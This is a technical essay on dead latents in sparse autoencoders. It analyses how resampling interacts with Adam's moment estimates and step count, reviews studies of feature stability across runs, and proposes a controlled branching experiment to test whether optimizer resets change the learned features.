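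Ghost gradients probably lead to the slow case more often, because they reach every dead latent on every input and their loss term is as large as the whole reconstruction loss. Google DeepMind's fix moves revived latents away from the slow case. If 1% of latents are dead, it makes the ghost gradients a hundred times smaller and r a hundred times larger.

A latent that fires once also loses its auxiliary gradient until it counts as dead again. With Gao and colleagues' window and batch size, Adam's second-moment estimate, v, barely decays in that time. With the same window and batches of 8,192 tokens, that takes about 1,220 steps, and v falls to 30% of its earlier value.

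Clearing m and v and restarting the latent's own count at its first ordinary gradient would remove both errors. It would also discard the momentum that was pushing z upwards, so the latent might die again. A more cautious option is to clear v and restart the count but keep m, rescaled to the size of the new gradient. No published tests support either option.

Resetting the optimizer state matters more when a program combines resampling with the auxiliary loss. A dead latent that the loss keeps selecting has up-to-date averages m and v, however long it has been silent. If the program gives the latent new weights without clearing these averages, they can move it by up to 9α in a direction based on the old weights.

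### Who still resamples

Resampling hasn't disappeared. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, used it for autoencoders whose dictionary vectors have only a few nonzero entries, and for ordinary ones as a baseline. The procedure differs from the 2023 recipe in several ways:

- It runs every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step training run.
- It replaces latents that fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 inputs, so some of them were still alive.
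- It seeds each latent from the reconstruction error instead of the input, which points directly at what is missing.
- It makes the encoder vector equal to the new dictionary vector, at full length.
- It stops if more than 80% of latents are dead.

The full-length encoder vector makes sense for a top-k autoencoder. A latent whose encoder vector is a fifth of the usual length might never be among the k largest activations, and then it would stay dead.

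The procedure gives new values for the weights and bias but doesn't mention Adam's averages or step count. If the program doesn't reset them, enough of v remains after 1,000 steps without activation to keep the new latent's steps below about 1.6α, provided its gradients are the same size as before the latent died. Clearing m and v without restarting the step count could produce larger steps. The omission may be harmless, but the description doesn't specify which treatment the experiments used.

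A more obvious problem with the seeding rule is that, taken literally, it gives every dead latent the same input, the one with the largest error in the current batch. In the ordinary version, this would make all the new latents identical. They still differ in the sparse version because each latent keeps different entries of that error. Only 0.6% of latents were dead in Mendoza-Smith's main ordinary autoencoder, so either few latents needed replacing or the code picks a different input for each.

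### Preventing deaths instead

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left so few latents dead that the team stopped resampling. It starts each encoder vector as a copy of its dictionary vector, with a length of about 0.1, and starts all biases at zero. The team found that resampling and ghost gradients didn't lower the loss further, but suggested that resampling live latents of low value might help. The optimizer's averages for those latents would be recent, so resetting them would matter more than it does for dead latents. The recipe lets the lengths of dictionary vectors vary, so it doesn't need to remove the part of their gradient that would change their length.

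In January 2025, Anthropic added a small penalty for latents that don't fire and described it as extremely helpful against dead latents. The recipe uses JumpReLU, which passes z through only when it exceeds a learned threshold θ. For each latent, the penalty is:

```
λ_P · ReLU(θ − f) · ‖d‖        with λ_P = 0.000003
```

The published formula defines f as the latent's output. That output is constant at zero below the threshold, so the penalty would mostly lower θ. The name "pre-act loss" suggests f should be z, in which case the penalty raises z directly.

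If so, such a tiny penalty works because a latent that never fires has no other gradient, and Adam scales the penalty's gradient up to full-sized steps. At that recipe's initial dictionary length of about 0.58, the bias gradient is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, well above the default ε. The bias therefore rises by almost the learning rate α per step, or about 0.2 in 1,000 steps at the recipe's default α of 0.0002. In a latent that fires often, the ordinary gradient is far larger and the penalty has little effect.

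When a latent revives, v is again too small. If the latent starts firing on one input in 10,000, with a bias gradient of about 1 each time, its average gradient becomes about 60 times larger. Even without any replacement, its steps then peak at around 6.5α, but the low learning rate limits the damage.

### Latents that are dead from the start

When activations have a large mean compared with their spread, many latents are dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues derive how many:

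```
γ = ‖mean‖ / ‖standard deviation‖
share with z < 0 on every input ≈ Φ(−4.26/γ)
```

The mean and standard deviation here are vectors with one entry per activation dimension, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant 4.26 is for a test on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives a death rate of about 30% at γ = 8 and 42% at γ = 20. Many more latents die from top-k competition, and on AlphaFold3, 98% of latents were dead at the start. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for deaths from negative z and 0.89 for deaths from top-k competition.

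Without an auxiliary loss, latents that have been dead since initialization have never received a gradient, so their m and v are exactly zero and clearing them changes nothing. If slow changes in the bias b_d revive one of these latents late in training, it overshoots, as it would if its m and v had been cleared without resetting the step count. Giving each latent its own step count, starting at its first gradient, prevents this.

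Resampling also works poorly while b_d is far from the mean input. New random encoder vectors are as likely to be dead as the old ones. Vectors copied from inputs point roughly along the mean, so their latents tend to fire on almost every input.

Starting b_d at the centre of the data, as Bricken and colleagues did, removes the cause of the initial deaths. Simon and colleagues found that this cut them from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to below 5% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred one with 8,192 latents (73).

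Centring failed on one model, Evo1, in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. After training with centring alone, 58% of latents were still dead. Rescaling the data to equalize the variance across directions reduced that share.

### The "feature starvation" analysis

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) attribute dead latents to overlapping dictionary vectors. When two vectors are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can switch the best sparse code from one to the other, and a single-layer encoder can't reproduce such jumps. To address this, they replace the usual sparsity penalty with one whose strength varies by latent, and add a small penalty on squared activations.

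On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the method left 39–55% of latents dead, compared with 80–88% for a top-k autoencoder. But it reconstructed the activations much less accurately, explaining 20% of the variance with about 32 active latents, compared with 51% for top-k. On the much smaller Pythia 70M, the method left fewer latents dead than top-k at 32 active latents, but more at 16.

The top-k autoencoders had no auxiliary loss, so the comparison doesn't cover the method people normally use. It's also unclear which part of the remedy keeps latents alive. Chaudhry and colleagues credit stronger penalties on very active latents, but their formula weakens the penalty on those latents and raises it to as much as ten times the normal level on rarely active ones.

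### Muon and Signum

Some people who train top-k autoencoders have fixed dead latents by replacing Adam with Muon or Signum, and estimate that this also cut training time by about half. They did not report how many latents died under each optimizer. In one experiment with several stacked top-k layers, latents still died under Muon, and more died with more layers. Lowering the learning rate reduced the share of dead latents to about 3%.

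Neither optimizer keeps a decaying second-moment estimate v, so neither overshoots the way Adam does. Signum moves every weight by α in the direction of m's sign, so the first step after a reset that clears m is exactly α. It also has no step count to restart.

Under Signum, when a latent stops firing, m shrinks but keeps its sign, so the weights keep moving by α per step until m is too small for the computer to store. With a decay rate of 0.9 and an m of 10⁻⁴, that takes more than 700 steps in 32-bit arithmetic. The weights drift by over 700α, compared with about 9α under Adam. This drift may make some dead latents fire again by chance, and it may move others further from firing. Resampling therefore has to clear m even when a latent has been silent for several hundred steps.

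Muon applies only to weight matrices, so programs usually train the biases with Adam. A new latent's encoder bias therefore needs its own step count, even though the latent's weights don't.

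## Testing whether the reset changes which features are learned

An oversized first step can turn a new latent away from its starting direction. But training may continue for hundreds of thousands of steps, and the latent could still end up with the same feature it would have learned without that step. There appears to be no published experiment that changes only how Adam's state is treated and then compares the trained features. The case for an effect therefore rests on inference from Adam's update rule and on experiments that varied something else.

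Comparing autoencoders from different papers doesn't help much, because many papers don't specify what happens to the optimizer state when units are reinitialized. For example, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives its resampling procedure line by line but doesn't mention m, v or the step count. The procedure points each new dictionary vector along the reconstruction error of a random input, gives the encoder vector the same direction and a tenth of the length, and sets the bias to zero.

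### How the treatment could change the features

The new latent may lose its starting direction. If the program clears m and v but keeps the shared step count, a short encoder vector can turn by more than 80 degrees in a dozen steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The latent then learns from whatever inputs activate it in its new direction, and these may have little to do with the badly reconstructed input it was initialized from. This matters only if the starting direction influences the final feature, and it should matter less at a learning rate of 0.00005, where the same vector turns by about 21 degrees.

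Early updates also affect which latents survive. If they push a new latent's z below zero on every input, the latent dies again, and the feature it would have learned may be missing from the finished autoencoder. A treatment that kills a third of the new latents changes the set of features even if the surviving latents learn the same features they would have learned otherwise.

Finally, multiple latents can correct the same reconstruction error, and v affects how fast each one moves. Suppose a new latent and a live one fire on the same inputs, and either could supply a missing component. The loss depends only on their combined output, so both stop moving once the total is right, and each supplies a share proportional to its speed. If the gradient is steady and the new latent's averages are cleared but its step count is shared, it moves 68α in 12 steps while the live one moves 12α, so it supplies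 85% of the component. If the new latent has its own count, the two shares are equal. If a stale v slows the new latent to a tenth of the normal speed, it supplies 9%.

Speed also depends on how often a latent fires. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that Adam only partly compensates for infrequent firing. When gradients are mostly noise, v is proportional to how often the latent fires, so the latent's speed is proportional to the square root of that frequency. A latent that fires a hundredth as often as another corrects the same error a tenth as fast, compared with a hundredth as fast under plain gradient descent. The calculation assumes that the active features are already known and that v is fixed at its long-run value.

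Copying the same typical v into every new latent removes Adam's partial compensation, so the rarer latent is again a hundred times slower until its own gradients have replaced the copied value. Clearing v avoids this because each latent then builds up v from its own gradients. Copying v may therefore favour common features over rare ones, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why the features might come out the same

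All the treatments use the same loss function, so if one set of features is clearly best for that loss, training might reach it from many different starting points.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue for this view mathematically, using an earlier theorem about sparse dictionaries. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly, using at most k vectors per input. Suppose also that within each dictionary, different combinations of at most k vectors never produce the same output. The two dictionaries must then contain the same vectors, apart from order and scale.

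A small test used data generated from 16 known vectors in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. A top-k autoencoder recovered the vectors with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder.

Real autoencoders don't meet the theorem's conditions. They never reconstruct their data exactly, and the theorem requires a particular set of k·C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active for each example, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n latents. For the small test, the theorem requires about 940,000 examples, but the test succeeded with 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the required number exceeds 10³⁶⁰. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds the perfect solutions it describes.

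Song and colleagues also found that a wide autoencoder can recover the true features and still vary between runs. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. When several latents match one feature equally well, different runs can learn different ones. Small differences in the early updates could plausibly determine which one a run learns.

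*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of optimizer matters less than one might expect. It compares SGD and Adam on a small model without a decoder, at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 with three seeds each. At the highest rate, Adam's loss was nearly 50% lower than SGD's, but its features were of comparable quality. However, the two optimizers may have learned different features, and the model's objective is unusual.

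### How much features vary between runs

To compare two autoencoders, a researcher first has to pair up their latents, because latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For dictionary vectors a_i and b_j of length 1, Song and colleagues average the similarities under that pairing:

```
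MCC = (1/n)·Σ |a_i · b_match(i)|
```

This is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), where n is the number of pairs. It equals 1 if both dictionaries contain the same vectors up to sign. When one dictionary holds the known features of synthetic data, the MCC measures how well the other recovers them. Other researchers measure the share of latents whose counterpart has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 16,384 others has a similarity of about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance.

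Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

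Even across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. In a separate comparison of two runs, one latent without a match in the other run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, and adding latents reduced it.

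Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their top-k autoencoders, with 16,384 latents on another layer of Pythia 160M, reached an MCC of about 0.80 between runs. This doesn't mean that the runs shared 80% of their latents, because the MCC also gives partial credit for weak matches. They also selected training settings for the highest agreement across three runs, so ordinary settings would probably give a lower figure. Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent fired:

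| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity to counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A resampled latent that learns a rare feature would vary a good deal between runs, however its optimizer state is handled. A test of the reset has to compare its results with the normal variation between runs for resampled latents, because the average over the whole dictionary would understate that variation.

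Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data order but different starting weights. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, with a counterpart in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5%. The 75% is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% partly because only the dictionary vectors had to match for a latent to count as a counterpart. The two studies also used different models, layers and autoencoder sizes.

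Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them affected the reconstruction much less. Longer training reduced the share of latents that were unstable, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Longer training is therefore unlikely to erase every difference that starts early.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that the starting vectors can affect the final dictionary. They pooled dictionary vectors from several runs, initialized new autoencoders with the vectors that recurred most often, and trained them briefly. These autoencoders reconstructed the data nearly as well as ordinary ones but had fewer unstable features. Similar reconstruction quality therefore doesn't imply similar dictionaries. However, the training may have been too brief for the vectors to move far.

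A run can capture the information in another run's latent without learning a counterpart to it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable dictionary vectors from different runs lie largely in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. They reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run represented the same plane with different vectors.

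These results show that starting weights alone can change which features an autoencoder learns, so the reset could plausibly change them too. But the seed experiments changed every starting weight in the network. A reset treatment changes only the early movement of some latents in a partly trained autoencoder, so its effect is probably smaller.

Data order could also change the features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. The seed controlled both the starting weights and the data samples, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

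### Recovery of known features under different learning rules

Researchers can use synthetic data to check whether a latent matches a true feature. *SynthSAEBench* generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. The most common features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Many features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only when a more general one does.

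Vafaii and colleagues used this data to test BeFOND, an autoencoder that has no encoder and instead works out which features are active through repeated updates. It learns with natural gradients, which measure a change in the weights by how much it alters the model's predictions. In the table, F1 measures how reliably the latents detect the rarest quarter of the features, where 1 is perfect. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents. BatchTopK applies the top-k limit to a whole batch instead of each input, and Matryoshka also trains smaller groups of latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

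| Method | MCC with true features | F1 on rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Repeated inference, Adam for the dictionary | 0.78 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | Fewer than 1 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |

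The first five rows are averages over three seeds, while each modified method ran once. Results vary widely between methods, so the training procedure affects which true features an autoencoder recovers. But the methods differ in how they infer active features as well as how they learn. Vafaii and colleagues also compared BeFOND with two variants that used ordinary gradients. BeFOND recovered more true features after 1,000 updates than either variant did after 100,000, but the team tuned each version separately, and ordinary gradient updates differ from Adam's.

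The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders are the closest published case to this question. Their training procedure resampled dead latents every 2,500 updates during the first 80% of training, pointed the new dictionary vectors along reconstruction errors, and reset Adam's moments. The description omits Adam's step count. The number of dead latents fell by at least 90%, and recovery improved greatly.

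This improvement can't be attributed to the reset, because the same recipes also changed the sparsity level and lowered the learning rate late in training. The modified BatchTopK improved almost as much without any resampling. The results do show that it matters whether latents survive. If a reset treatment left thousands of new latents dead, the autoencoder would probably miss many features. But keeping latents alive isn't enough. Another method in the same comparison had only two dead latents on average and an MCC of 0.81, below the modified JumpReLU's 0.86 with 367 dead.

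### Adam's averages as part of a neuron

In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove general results about how a network's neurons move during training. To include Adam, they treat a neuron's m and v as part of the neuron, along with its weights. Under this definition, two reinitialized latents with equal weights but different m and v left over from before the reset count as different neurons. If a latent had its own step count, that would be part of the neuron too.

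Neurons that start out identical stay identical, because the learning rule treats all neurons alike. Two latents seeded from the same input therefore remain copies after a full reset. If the optimizer keeps their old averages, and these differ, the two can separate, so the choice of reset could determine whether an autoencoder learns one feature or two.

The second result limits how quickly two neurons can approach or separate. Let η be the learning rate, and let K measure how sharply a neuron's update responds to small changes in the network. In one step, the distance D between two neurons changes to a value within these limits:

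```
(1 − ηK)·D  ≤  new distance  ≤  (1 + ηK)·D
```

If ηK is below 1, two different neurons can never merge completely, but they can become practically identical. With ηK = 0.01, a thousand steps could shrink the distance between them to about 1/23,000 of its original size or enlarge it 21,000-fold. These limits are too wide to guarantee that different treatments lead to different features.

The second result also assumes that a small change in a neuron causes only a limited change in its update. Yang and colleagues prove that Adam treats all neurons alike, but they don't prove that it meets this assumption. The assumption fails near v = 0, where a reset puts a new latent, because a tiny change in v there can greatly change 1/√v. The theory therefore gives a good reason to count Adam's state as part of what a program replaces, but it can't predict which features the latents will learn.

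### A controlled test

A direct test would start several training runs from one saved autoencoder and change only the treatment of Adam's state:

1. Train an autoencoder until just before a resampling. Save its weights, m, v, step count, random-number state and position in the training data.
2. Choose the dead latents and compute their new weights once. Load the same values into every branch.
3. Start one branch for each of the five treatments compared earlier: keep m and v; clear both and keep the shared count; clear both and give each new latent its own count; clear m and copy a typical v from live latents; clear both, use own counts and add a ten-step warm-up for the new latents.
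4. Run all five branches on the same remaining data in the same order. Then repeat the set with three other orders of that data.
5. Repeat everything from two more autoencoders trained with different seeds.

This gives 60 branches. Branches with the same treatment but different data orders show how much the features vary when Adam's state isn't the cause. Running one branch twice with identical settings is also worthwhile, because some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow during training.

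Another pair of branches should use the same treatment but initialize the new latents from different inputs. If these branches agree as closely as branches initialized from the same inputs, the starting direction has little influence on the final feature, so losing that direction can't matter much. This comparison takes little enough compute to run first.

Several other parts of training could confound the comparison. Resampling should stop after the branch point, because otherwise the branches would soon differ in which latents they replace. Any auxiliary loss should be off, because it would itself give dead latents gradients. Some programs automatically adjust the sparsity penalty to hold the number of active latents steady, as *SynthSAEBench* does for JumpReLU. These adjustments would differ between branches, so all branches should replay one recorded schedule of penalties.

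*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warms up the learning rate for the whole autoencoder after resampling, which would also hide part of any effect of the reset. The main test should omit this warm-up, and a second set of branches could include it to check whether the reset still matters.

The synthetic part of the test needs enough dead latents to resample. *SynthSAEBench* recommends autoencoders with 4,096 latents, which take 15–20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU. But at that width, Vafaii and colleagues counted fewer than 55 dead latents in each BatchTopK and Matryoshka run, and at most two in each JumpReLU run. Their unmodified JumpReLU autoencoder with 16,384 latents had about 8,000 dead latents. The wider autoencoder would take longer to train but would have enough dead latents for the test.

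Layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents is a convenient choice for the language model, because Gerasimov and colleagues have already measured how features vary between seeds there. We can use the synthetic data to test whether a treatment recovers more true features, but *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a linear direction and uses simplified hierarchies and correlations. We therefore also need the language model to test whether any effect carries over to real activations.

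At the end of training, the researcher should match the full dictionaries from two branches one to one, then find each new latent's match. Matching only the new latents with each other would miss cases where an old latent learned the feature. Because all branches from one checkpoint share latent numbers, it also helps to compare each new latent with the latent of the same number in another branch. If the two differ but each has a good match elsewhere, the latents have exchanged features and the autoencoder as a whole has lost nothing.

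Each proposed cause should leave its own trace:

| Possible cause | What to record | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the starting direction | Angle between each new vector and its starting direction after 12, 100 and 1,000 steps | Latents that turn further are less likely to find the same feature as in other branches |
| Survival | Which new latents are alive at the same steps and at the end | One treatment repeatedly leaves more of them dead |
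| Unequal speed | How much new and old latents each contribute on the inputs used as seeds | Faster new latents take over more of the missing component and keep it |

The angles need to be measured at the start because the trained vectors alone don't show whether a latent lost its direction immediately or moved gradually to a better feature.

### Reading the results

In the invented example below, each branch replaces 500 latents, and a counterpart must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Every row compares branches with different data orders, so ordinary variation affects all three rows equally.

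| Comparison | New latents alive | Those with a counterpart | Share of all 500 | Share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own count with own count | 450 | 360 | 72% | 80% |
| Shared count with own count, result A | 300 | 240 | 48% | 80% |
| Shared count with own count, result B | 300 | 150 | 30% | 50% |

In result A, the share of all 500 latents with a counterpart falls from 72% to 48% because the shared count kills latents. The latents that stay alive still learn the usual features: 240 of the 300 live latents in the shared-count branch have a counterpart, about as many as in a random sample of 300 live latents from an own-count branch. In result B, even the live latents learn different features more often than data order alone would explain.

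Surviving latents may fire more often than the ones that died, and features that fire often agree better between runs. The random sample from the own-count branch should therefore have a similar mix of firing rates to the latents it is compared with.

Judging the effect requires comparing branches with different data orders as well as branches with the same one. Suppose 20% of new latents lack a counterpart when only the treatment differs, and 20% also lack one when only the data order differs. The treatment has then changed the features of that particular run, but perhaps only as any small disturbance would. The effect is consistent only if branches with the same treatment agree better across data orders than branches with different treatments do.

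The 300 latents in one branch also aren't independent, because they compete within the same network, so uncertainty should be estimated from the variation between branches and between the three starting autoencoders. If own-count branches agree on 77% to 83% of live latents, a result of 50% would be strong evidence of an effect, while 78% would be no evidence of one.

The strongest evidence for an effect would be a gap like result B in all three starting autoencoders, together with a difference in the true features recovered from synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* divides the number of different true features that the latents match best by the number of latents, so several latents that match the same feature count as one discovery. If one treatment found more of the rare features with the same number of live latents, that would be a practical reason to prefer it.

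A lower match rate on the language model alone would be harder to interpret. The researcher should check whether the unmatched dictionary vectors from both treatments span the same part of the activation space, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for unstable features. If they do, the treatment may have changed only how the autoencoder divides up the same information. Written explanations can't answer this question, because Gerasimov and colleagues also got high explanation scores from autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

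It would be evidence against an effect if runs agreed as closely between treatments as within them, latents survived at similar rates, and both treatments recovered true features equally well, including rare ones. The branches would probably still differ after 100 steps, but it matters more whether the difference lasts. When researchers exchanged values of v in small networks, the difference in adaptation had almost disappeared after 500 updates. If the treatments converge in the same way, the reset affects how quickly new latents learn but not what they learn.

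A negative result would apply only to settings like those in the test. At a low learning rate, new latents may hardly leave their starting directions under any treatment, so the test should include learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.00005. The length of the inactivity window also matters, because after 12,500 silent steps, keeping m and v is almost the same as clearing them under a shared count. Those two branches should therefore agree almost as closely as two identical runs. If they don't, the code probably contains a mistake, and the researcher should find it before interpreting the other branches.
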